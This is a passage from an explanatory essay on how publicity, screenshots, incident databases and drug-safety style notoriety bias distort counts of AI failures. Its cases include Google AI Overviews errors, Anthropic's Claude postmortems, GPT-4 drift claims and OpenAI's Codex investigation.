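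Specialists' questions also contain information that a patient would not provide. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested how models respond to patients' beliefs about their illnesses, using cases from medical question sets, rewritten in the first person. The paper acknowledges that even these cases contain clinical terms and details that a layperson would be very unlikely to give. For example, one imaginary patient suspects "chronic frontal sinusitis with cutaneous fistula". The researchers do not think this changes their main findings. The added detail matters less for testing whether a model gives in to a patient than for estimating how often patients get a wrong diagnosis.

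Laypeople may ask legal questions based on false premises that no lawyer would use. A tenant might ask how to enforce a "three-day right to cancel" a lease when local law gives no such right. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept such a premise and build its answer on it, and suggests that vague lay wording could lead to more hallucinations. The paper bases this argument on how people without lawyers describe their problems and does not measure an error rate. If the argument is correct, lawyers who use the same chatbot will seldom see the error, because they won't ask the question that produces it.

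To test whether specialists' reports are a reasonable guide to the errors that laypeople receive, an analyst can give a model the same problems in specialists' words and in laypeople's words. They are if the answers are equally accurate. Otherwise, specialists need to grade the answers to laypeople's own questions.

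## How shareability and earlier controversy decide what becomes known

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, have caused two scandals that became public in different ways. In May 2024, within about two weeks of the feature's US launch, people were sharing screenshots in which it suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza, an error anyone could recognize. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that it was also giving misleading medical answers. Those errors became news because journalists looked for them and asked health experts to assess what they found.

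### What makes a failure spread

The medical answers were far more dangerous. Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Experts cited by Stuff (2026) said this was the exact opposite of the right advice and might increase patients' risk of dying. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’* describes another answer that listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. People with serious liver disease can have normal results, so a reader might wrongly skip a follow-up appointment.

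Google disputed the findings, saying its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. *The Guardian*, Search Engine Journal's article about the investigation, adds that the company called many of the examples "incomplete screenshots". A reader with no medical training could not have settled that dispute, but could see that the glue answer was wrong.

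A failure spreads most easily if it fits in a screenshot, needs no specialist knowledge, amuses or shocks people, happens again for anyone who tries it, and was public from the start. The two Google answers compare as follows:

| Quality | Glue on pizza | Liver test ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Fits in a screenshot | Yes | The answer fits, but not an explanation of what it leaves out |
| Needs no specialist knowledge | Yes | No |
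| Amuses or shocks | Yes | Only people who know the danger |
| Anyone can reproduce it | Yes, for a time | Yes, for a time |
| Public from the start | No, only the searcher saw it | No, only the searcher saw it |

Both answers were easy to reproduce, so the liver answer probably stayed obscure because readers couldn't see the error and wouldn't have found it funny. Two cases can't prove this, but in *From Incidents to Insights*, a study of the AI Incident Database, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) also expect the press to favour surprising or controversial incidents and to miss harms that nobody has yet described clearly.

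Some output is public even if no one posts a screenshot. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people privately but also replies to them publicly on the social network X. After an update in late December 2025, people used it to sexualise pictures of real women and children. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, and xAI restricted its image tools.

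Outsiders can attempt an estimate like that when a chatbot posts its output publicly. If users had made the same pictures in private chats, only xAI could have counted them, and the women might never have learned that the pictures existed. Anyone comparing chatbots from public evidence alone will therefore see many of Grok's failures and few of those its rivals produce in private.

Fakes can spread for the same reasons as real failures. Google said in *AI Overviews*, its account of the 2024 episode, that people had shared a very large number of faked screenshots. Some showed dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars or smoking while pregnant, which Google said had never appeared. Google had an interest in dismissing damaging pictures and gave no count of the fakes. But it admitted that other odd answers were real, including one to "How many rocks should I eat?", and anyone could fake a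 screenshot with a basic image editor.

### One failure, thousands of posts

Most of the posts in a social media search for "glue pizza" may be copies of one screenshot, or jokes about it. Others come from people who saw the story and typed the question themselves. A few may come from people who got the AI's answer before it was famous.

Suppose an analyst collects 5,000 posts, all of them genuine. Of these, 4,800 repeat one original screenshot, 190 show new answers that people obtained after hearing the story, and 10 show answers that people received independently. The collection contains 201 occurrences, counting the original, but only 11 arose in ordinary use. The other 190 show that the failure was easy to reproduce, which helps the engineer who has to fix it, but they don't show how often it affected people who were looking for cooking advice.

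Google described the same kind of traffic in 2024, when it noticed nonsensical searches that seemed aimed at producing errors. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, compares the episode with a prank that in 2005 made President George W. Bush's official biography the top result for "miserable failure".

An analyst can separate the kinds of post by grouping identical images and wordings, then looking for the date of each original exchange. Posts that appear after the story broke need a further check, because the people posting may have been testing the model rather than using it. Cropped screenshots often lack a date, and it is safer to leave undated posts out of any estimate of frequency.

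Incident databases remove duplicates by treating all the articles about one event as a single incident. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, it held 4,743 reports of 962 incidents, or nearly five per incident. Individual incidents had between 1 and 58 reports. The number often depends on one prolific volunteer, although the database's designers had hoped it would indicate how much interest an incident had attracted. One such volunteer told the researchers that they stopped adding articles when the new ones contained nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

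Merging articles into one entry can also hide how often a problem occurred. An entry might describe one embarrassing answer or a fault that affected thousands of people, such as the one in Grok's image editing. Counting incidents gives both the same weight, so an analyst has to read the entry to learn the scale.

### Famous prompts get repaired

Once a model's answer to a question has embarrassed a company, the company has a strong reason to change that answer. Reports about it then stop, even if the model still makes the same kind of mistake on other questions.

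After its search answers advised adding glue to pizza, Google said that it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions and limits on satire and forum posts as sources, and that it does not simply fix searches one by one. But in June a software developer found that asking "how much glue to add to pizza" still brought up the advice. 9to5Google reports that the new answer drew on news articles about the first one, which had drawn on a forum post. Android Authority also reports that the new answer relied on coverage of the original mistake. The Verge, a technology site, got the same result before Google apparently disabled that search too.

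The software originally seems to have failed by repeating a joke from a web page as if it were serious. In June it repeated a mistake described in a news story as if it were correct, so publicity about the error had given it new material to repeat. Google had blocked the well-known wording and reduced its use of forums, but these changes did not stop the error.

Google handled the liver question similarly. After the Guardian's report, two searches that asked in plain words for the normal range of liver test results no longer produced an AI Overview. The Independent reports that "lft reference range", which uses the usual abbreviation for "liver function test", still did. When the newspaper pointed this out, Google said it was reviewing the new examples. iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* says that a few hours after that article appeared,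 the reworded searches had also stopped producing overviews. People could still ask Google's separate AI Mode the question.

The British Liver Trust, a charity, welcomed the removals but worried that the scrutiny amounted to "nit-picking a single search result". Google could switch off one overview without dealing with health answers in general. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* that overviews on cancer and mental health remained, and that Google defended them as linking to reputable sources. In November 2026 the charity, by then called Liver UK (2026), joined an open letter asking the British government for safety standards and for monitoring of how AI health information affects patients.

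After these removals, the lack of further complaints about liver ranges is no evidence that the software had improved, because users can't complain about an overview that no longer appears. The removals also don't prove that Google's other health answers were wrong.

Publicity can greatly distort report counts. Suppose the same weakness affects 1,000 different questions, and users ask each one 100 times a month, so the problem occurs 100,000 times. One question becomes famous and attracts 99% of the reports. If the developer blocks that question, reports fall by 99%, but occurrences in ordinary use fall by only 0.1%.

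An analyst can check whether a repair fixes more than the famous wording by rephrasing the question, then trying different questions that could cause the same mistake. For the glue example, these might involve recipes that appear only in jokes, or articles that quote bad advice to criticise it. If only the original wording now works, the fault is still there. It's best to write these questions before the repair and run them both before and after it, since a question the model already answered correctly can't show an improvement.

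### How controversy produces more reports

Publicity about a problem can increase the number of reports, for example by giving people a name for something they had noticed only vaguely. The phrase "ChatGPT psychosis" may have done this for some families. A man whose sister spends every night discussing her cosmic mission with a chatbot might have told friends only that she was behaving oddly. Once he has heard the phrase, he can search for it, find other families and write to the company.

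Publicity also prompts people to look for the same failure, some by rereading old conversations and others by trying to provoke it. It also gives journalists a story into which they can fit the next case. Stuff opened its article on the Guardian's medical findings by recalling the glue and the rocks, and Mathur ended hers with the feature's earlier viral errors. A medical mistake by a less notorious product would have had no such history to mention, and an editor might have found it less interesting.

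Publicity can change every term in the formula for the expected number of reports, N[p r + (1 − p) f]. Curious people raise the number of conversations, N, and if they ask questions designed to make the model fail, they also raise the prevalence of the problem, p. The reporting rate, r, rises as people learn to recognise the problem. Fakes and mistaken attributions raise the rate of false reports, f. Of these changes, only a higher r makes the count a more complete record of problems in ordinary use.

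People can also lose interest in a familiar problem. Once it is widely known that chatbots invent references, users are less likely to report another case, and editors are less likely to want the story. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, warned in Booth's article against letting existing harms become "part of the background noise".

### Measured cases from drug safety

Reports of a problem increase after publicity about it, whether or not the problem has become more common. Drug regulators call this notoriety bias or stimulated reporting. They have studied it for much longer than AI companies have, because they collect voluntary reports of suspected side effects and also issue public warnings about them.

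In France, researchers compared reports in the national database before and after four safety alerts. One alert linked pergolide, a drug for Parkinson's disease, to damaged heart valves. The database held no such reports before the alert and 63 after it. Five of the 63 cases had occurred before the alert, so doctors or patients had evidently either known of the damage and not reported it, or discovered it later.

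Publicity about one drug can also affect others. After the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, reports that linked other statins to a serious form of muscle breakdown rose from 25 to 63. The researchers measured the change with a reporting odds ratio, which compares one drug's reports with those for all the others:

reporting odds ratio = (a/b) / (c/d)

Here a and b are the numbers of reports about the drug that do and don't mention the side effect, and c and d are the same counts for other drugs. The ratio for the remaining statins rose from 5.8 to 9.4, though the margins of error overlapped. Comparing one kind of complaint with the rest doesn't remove the effect of publicity, because publicity changes the mix of complaints. The ratio doesn't always rise, however. Reports of tuberculosis in patients taking infliximab, an arthritis drug, rose from two to seven after an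 alert while the ratio fell, but such small numbers show little.

About 70,000 people in New Zealand took thyroxine, a replacement for a missing thyroid hormone, and for more than 30 years the only funded brand was Eltroxin. In 2007 the manufacturer moved production from Canada to Germany and changed the tablet's inactive ingredients. The new tablets looked different, and some people said they tasted different. The country's monitoring centre had received 14 reports of suspected reactions in the previous 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change.

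The timing suggests that press coverage caused the increase in reports. bpac NZ, which publishes guidance for the country's doctors, had recorded 462 reports by 4 August 2008, 419 of which arrived after media coverage in mid-June. Reports came in at roughly one a week in the eight months before the coverage and about 60 a week afterwards. Pharmacies were still introducing the tablets, so more patients were taking them by the end, but that could hardly explain a fiftyfold increase.

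Reports also varied with local coverage. Auckland, where the news media gave the story little emphasis, had 31% of the population and produced 16% of the reports. Three regions whose newspapers covered it extensively had 22% of the population and produced 41% of the reports. People in those regions reported about three and a half times as often as people in Auckland. The tablets were the same everywhere, although newspapers may also have written more where more people were already complaining.

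In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared symptom reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories about the tablets.

| Television story | Median reports a day before | Median reports a day after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 |

The rise after the third story was small enough to be chance. After the first story, reports of symptoms the programme had mentioned increased the most, and after the second, only those reports increased significantly.

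Independent tests found that the new tablets contained the right amount of thyroxine and were equivalent to the old ones in their effect on the average patient. Early commentators concluded that most people were blaming the tablets for unrelated symptoms, partly out of distrust of the government's drug-buying agency. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue instead that patients normally report very few side effects and that the publicity corrected some of this underreporting.

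The number of reports can't settle the dispute. Even if the old and new tablets are equivalent on average, perhaps 5% of patients could feel a change, which would be 3,500 people, more than twice the number of reports. But many of the reported symptoms, such as eye pain and itching, are not signs of too little thyroid hormone. A reaction to the new inactive ingredients might explain some of those. Both explanations fit the television results, since a programme that mentions itchy eyes could make patients notice an itch they already had, or make them blame the tablets for hay fever.

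### Evidence against a general effect

Dramatic cases attract researchers, so they may give a misleading impression of what usually happens. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of US Food and Drug Administration alerts. For the 43 drugs where this was possible, the study also measured the change in reports around a "sham alert", an arbitrary date 15 months before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% after seven of the real alerts and after seven of the sham ones. The median change was 1% for real alerts and 9% for sham ones. Results for the specific side effects named in the alerts gave no more support to the theory that alerts stimulate reporting.

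*Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* reached a similar conclusion from 31 drugs. After an alert, reports increased for 11 of the drugs and fell or stayed the same for the other 20.

The sham dates are an imperfect comparison. In the longer version of the test, the year after a sham alert was the year leading up to the real one. If a growing number of reports prompted the FDA to issue its alert, reports would rise after the sham date too, making a real effect of publicity harder to see. Four of the five authors also worked for AdverseEvents, a company that presumably benefits if people consider such reports reliable. But neither objection makes the result evidence for a strong effect. Most alerts probably change reporting very little, while a few change it enormously.

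Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the effect of an alert may depend on how serious the side effect is and how much media coverage it gets. An official notice to doctors reaches a limited audience, while the Eltroxin story was on television and in the local papers for months. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of methods, lists media attention among the outside causes to rule out before treating a cluster of reports as a real signal.

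### How far the comparison carries to AI

A viral failure of an AI model is more like the Eltroxin story than a routine FDA alert, because it reaches the public through the media, often with screenshots that show people what to look for. The American results are a better guide to quieter announcements, such as a developer's technical note about a known weakness, which may have no visible effect on complaints.

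The comparison with drug side effects fails in two respects. First, someone who has read about a chatbot's mistake can retype the question repeatedly, whereas a patient can't easily produce a side effect on demand. Publicity about AI can therefore create real occurrences as well as reports. Second, a conversation with a chatbot usually leaves a written record, which helps analysts. A developer that has kept the conversation can read what the model wrote, while nobody can inspect an itch that a patient felt last week.

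Suppose a model has a million conversations a month, 1,000 of them contain a certain problem, and users normally report one of the 1,000. After a newspaper story about the problem, the number of reports rises to about 20. All 20 might be genuine, because users now report one occurrence in 50. Or users might still report only one real occurrence, and the other reports come from people who read the story and misjudged a good answer. That would require only one mistaken report in about 50,000 unaffected conversations. Both explanations produce the same total, but reading the transcripts for a few minutes would show which was right.

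This works best when the problem is visible in the text, such as an invented court case. Whether an answer is cold, flattering or lazy depends more on the reader's judgment, and an article about lazy chatbots may change how people see the same reply. Reviewers who have read the article may be influenced too, so they should judge reported conversations mixed with ordinary ones, without knowing which are which.

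There is less direct evidence from AI. Google says that practically no one asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots went viral, and points readers to its public search statistics. That supports the claim that publicity created new searches, but Google did not say how many complaints those searches led to. It also reported violations of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. That figure covers harmful, obscene or similarly prohibited answers and excludes ordinary mistakes. It would count a question that a million people typed only once. Atherton told Booth that the growth in recorded AI incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny, but he did not say how much.

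### What this does to databases built from news

Booth reports that incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were recorded in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Booth also reports that harmful uses of AI by scammers and other malicious people had risen eightfold since 2022.

Any increase measured from 2022 is probably overstated. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a study on the database's own blog, found that the database took in fewer reports that year because of a limitation in data collection. The comparison between 2024 and 2025 doesn't have this problem, although greater media interest could still account for some of the rise.

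Chen and colleagues, who were students at George Washington University, used software to group the database's reports by subject. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent from 2015 to 2018. Coverage of self-driving cars kept growing after that, while coverage of robots fell sharply, which the students took as a sign that journalists had shifted their attention. By 2019 more reports covered social effects such as predictive policing, and in 2023 ChatGPT brought a surge of reports about language models. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, and some of these changes surely reflect changes in the technology. Still, it would be unwise to treat the drop in robot coverage as evidence that robots had become safer.

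OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* finds comparable shifts in its own collection, which is automated. It sorts the coverage into 14 themes, some of which take up a growing share, some a shrinking share, while others come and go. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of articles about it grows. If articles about privacy increased from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share would fall from 10% to 5%.

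Coverage also depends on where a newspaper is published. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 English-language articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each of three kinds of risk.

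| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

Discrimination appears in a much smaller share of Indian articles than of Israeli ones. This could reflect different events, different editors or both, and there is no way to tell which from the articles alone. The AI Incident Database adds further selection because its reports come almost exclusively from English-language media. A chatbot that gives bad advice only in Tamil could therefore go unrecorded for a long time.

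Coverage also varies with an outlet's political leaning. Among the American articles, 36.1% of those from right-biased outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% from left-biased outlets. The two groups often covered different incidents. Right-biased outlets wrote about Google's Gemini portraying the founding fathers as people of colour, while left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour. A database whose volunteers read mainly one kind of outlet would contain many discrimination cases but miss many that the other side considered important.

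The least covered category in all six countries, appearing in 9.3% of articles, was the risk that people rely on AI too much or lose control over their own decisions. Affected users also seldom report this kind of dependence, so articles and user reports don't make up for each other's gaps. The classifier was least accurate in this category, which may partly explain the low figure. Booth reports that incidents in the same broad category, including cases of "ChatGPT psychosis", rose in 2025, so coverage may have grown since.

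Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, partly because many were behind paywalls, so their figures describe the freely available press better than the press as a whole.

Counts by company have a similar problem. More than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Atherton said that when a scam circulates on Facebook, the reports implicate Facebook's owner, Meta, but usually omit the tool the scammer used. A developer may therefore rarely appear in the records even if careful criminals often use its image generator.

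### What such collections are still good for

Atherton accepts that reported cases are a fraction of what people experience, but he maintains that news is one of the best public sources. Journalists can investigate things that companies would rather not disclose, and one well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. A hospital considering a chatbot can look up how similar systems have failed and test for those failures without knowing how common they are.

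Richards and colleagues make a different case for the database. They accept that press articles rarely contain enough technical detail for engineers to avoid repeating a mistake, but the articles do record how companies, victims, courts and legislators behaved afterwards. They studied 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having an official response from the developer or the organisation using the system. Of the tagged reports, 97% did not meet the database's definition of such a response. Many instead described what victims, campaigners or politicians had done.

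Incidents in which nobody could identify either the developer or the user of the system made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. Most involved deepfakes. In Westfield, New Jersey, students circulated fake nude pictures of girls at their high school. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to teach pupils about the misuse of AI, and legislators took up the issue, although the police never recovered the images. By contrast, identifiable technology companies often made little or no formal response when their products harmed users.

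Selection affects this evidence as well. The incidents with the most recorded responses were also the most controversial and had the most articles, and if a company quietly compensates a victim, that response may never be recorded. Richards and colleagues try to limit the problem by comparing similar incidents that did and didn't draw a response, and they make no claims about AI incidents in general. A headteacher drafting a policy on deepfakes can still use the Westfield case to work out whom to call first, regardless of how many other schools have had a similar incident.

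## What a rise or fall in complaints can mean

Complaints about a model that has not changed can rise when it gets publicity, when more people or different people use it, when reporting gets easier, or when users come to expect more. An analyst who sees the count double has to weigh these causes against the obvious explanation, that the model has got worse.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
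|---|---|---|
| Worse model | More failures on tasks the model used to handle, often from a particular date | Answers to the same questions from the old and new versions |
| More use | Complaints rise in step with conversations | Complaints per 1,000 conversations |
| Different users or tasks | The overall rate rises, but not among long-standing users doing the same work | Rates within each group of users and each kind of task |
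| Easier channel | Reports jump when the new form or button appears | Complaints typed in the chat, which the form does not affect |
| Publicity | Reports follow a news story and echo its wording | Dates of the failures themselves |
| Higher expectations | A slow rise, even for versions that never changed | Blind ratings of a fixed old version |

Several of these causes often occur together, since a new model can bring new users, press coverage and higher expectations in the same week. Complaints can also fall because users left, the feedback form became harder to find or press coverage declined.

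The most direct check is to ask the model the same questions before and after the suspected change, but a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends first comparing two samples from the same unchanged model to learn how large a difference chance alone produces, then deliberately changing a model by a known amount to see whether the test detects it. A tester who finds no difference should also state how large a change the test could have missed. If each version gets its own random set of questions, the test needs about 2,900 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77% correct (at the usual 5% significance level). Using the same questions for both versions reduces that number, but a developer who asks a few hundred and sees no difference has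 probably not ruled out a fall of that size.

Outsiders often cannot run the comparison because the developer has withdrawn the old version or replaced it under the same name. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### When users come to expect more

Higher expectations are difficult to detect in ordinary use, because the model, its users and their questions all change at once. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, avoided this problem by using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.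 For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

Voters had not become worse at telling answers apart, because in 2024 the stronger model in a pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. A simple model fits this pattern. A voter who sees the two answers as having quality q₁ and q₂ rejects both when

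max(q₁, q₂) < t

where t is the lowest quality the voter will accept. If t rises as models in general improve, an old model gets more rejections without changing, while its ranking against other old models stays the same. Voters may instead have learned to spot more flaws, which lowers q₁ and q₂, and the votes cannot distinguish the two. The study also identified voters by network address, so one "voter" could be a whole office. And it had no text of the questions, only labels for their difficulty and content, which may have missed a gradual shift to harder ones.

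Models improved greatly over these 15 months. A typical model from the end would be expected to score about 78% against one from the start. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A developer can therefore make a much better model and see no fall in complaints. But a drift of about two points a month cannot explain complaints that double in a week.

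The long-term trend also depends on more than expectations. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from Reddit forums about AI models. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025. Among posts about Anthropic, it fell from 49% to 27% over the last two of those years. A general rise in expectations should have increased the negative share for both companies. Anthropic's improvement could be due to better products or to an influx of programmers who liked its coding assistant, Claude Code.

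Raw counts would have been misleading here, because 68% of the posts came from OpenAI's forums and only 6.5% from Anthropic's. Many of the negative posts were not about the quality of answers. Discussion of DeepSeek's R1 model focused on censorship and access as well as reliability, and political arguments affected how people received Grok 3.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

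In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | When | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August, with a fix on 4 September that took two weeks to reach everyone | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4, repeatedly for some people |
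| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code |
| The likeliest next word sometimes vanished from the options | From late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

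The 30% is larger because it counts people, and each person sends many messages. If every message had the same 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the errors clustered, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some people had a long run of poor answers while others had none, so their reports contradicted each other.

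Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff did not immediately connect the two because the change seemed ordinary. Reports later helped with one repair. After removing the vanishing-word fault from a small model, Haiku 3.5, engineers noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and they undid the change there too.

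### Why overlapping faults look like noise

A fault that affects few requests barely changes the total number of complaints. If a company receives 1,000 complaints on an ordinary day, give or take 100, and a fault makes 0.8% of requests ten times as likely to draw a complaint, the expected total rises to 1,072, which is within the normal daily variation. If the same fault affected 16% of requests, the expected total would be 2,440.

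Each additional fault raises the number of complaints a little without making the cause any clearer. One person reports Thai characters, another a syntax error and a third an answer that seems vaguely stupid. An engineer looking for a single cause will not find one, and may dismiss the complaints as ordinary grumbling. The faults also start and stop on different days, so the rise in complaints has no clear beginning or end. Other customers may truthfully report no problems. The routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected fewer than 0.0004% on Google's.

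Sorting complaints by symptom makes a fault easier to see. If one complaint a day normally mentions foreign characters, 20 in a day will stand out, even though 19 extra complaints would be hard to notice in a total of 1,000. Sorting by model, cloud service or chip type helps in the same way, though usually only the developer knows which type of chip produced an answer.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

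Complaints from Claude Code users were justified again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three separate changes to the product, none of which altered the underlying models.

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how much the model reasons before answering | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
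| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level to reduce long delays and told users in a message inside the product. The company meant to delete old reasoning only once per idle session, but a bug repeated the deletion at every turn. An unrelated internal experiment and a change to the display hid the bug from staff, who took over a week to find the cause. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of testing, but when the company later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

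As in 2025, Anthropic says the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation. It credits the eventual fixes to people who used the feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

The most detailed public complaint came on 2 April from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at chip company AMD. VentureBeat (2026) reports that she analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude did less research before editing code than it used to, and gave up sooner. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed her main conclusion. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) later judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched the three causes, though Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims.

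Her logs were less reliable as evidence of the decline's cause and date. She put its start in February, before any of the three changes. Cherny pointed out that another change that month had hidden the model's reasoning from view, though he said it had not reduced the reasoning. The logs may have shown a real decline, a change in what they recorded, or both.

Many users went further and accused Anthropic of secretly weakening the model to save computing capacity. The company denies this, and users cannot tell from worse code alone what caused the decline. However, both postmortems are Anthropic's own accounts, and outsiders cannot inspect its systems to check them. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison accepted the company's explanation, concluding that the complaints reflected real problems but that the models did not cause them (Willison, 2026).

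Some of the evidence that spread most widely was poor. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and called this proof that Anthropic had "nerfed" the model. According to VentureBeat, the outside researcher Paul Calcraft found that the earlier result covered six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in common, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By Anthropic's dates, the announcement also came during a six-day gap when none of the three changes was in effect, though BridgeMind may have run the test earlier. Someone who checked only this claim could have wrongly dismissed the whole controversy.

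### Complaints that proved less than people thought

In 2023, many enthusiasts believed that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse, and a study in July seemed to confirm it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions on several tasks. In the paper's current edition, when asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% accuracy to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

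The original test used only prime numbers. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor responded by testing 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Both were mostly guessing, but on a test of only primes, the change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in ability.

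The current edition includes 500 non-primes, but they are easier than the ones in the reply, which had no prime factors below 30. About two-thirds of the non-primes in the range are even or end in 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4 may have done more than check the last digit, since its working was mostly sound in the eight cases the researchers read closely. But the score alone is weak evidence that GPT-4 had an ability in March and lost it by June.

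The study did establish that GPT-4's behaviour had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish behaviour, which developers adjust regularly with cheap further training, from capability, which comes from the long and expensive training beforehand. They accept that a change in behaviour can ruin methods users have worked out by trial and error, so people whose prompts stopped working had a fair complaint. Neither the complaints nor the study showed that GPT-4 had become less capable, or confirmed the popular rumour that OpenAI had weakened it to save money. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the model was improving or declining.

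Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more of the flaws now that the novelty had worn off. Chatbot Arena votes, which begin in May 2023, give this some support, because voters became harsher towards versions that had not changed.

A dispute from 2025 is better documented because the developer looked for a fault and published its findings. Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, grew around the launch of a new Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI's main product figures showed no immediate sign of a decline, but the company assigned a team of engineers to investigate full-time. Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that they had found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

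They did find several small ones. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also summarises a conversation that gets too long, and each summary makes later work less accurate. A growing share of sessions had reached that point. More people were using Codex, more often and with more complicated setups. Users who said it was failing them more often may have been right even if the model had stayed the same, because they were using it in situations it handled badly.

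OpenAI also introduced a better feedback command during the investigation and encouraged people to use it. Staff were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day, but that number is not evidence of a decline in performance because the company had asked for more reports. The new command does not explain the original complaints, which came before it.

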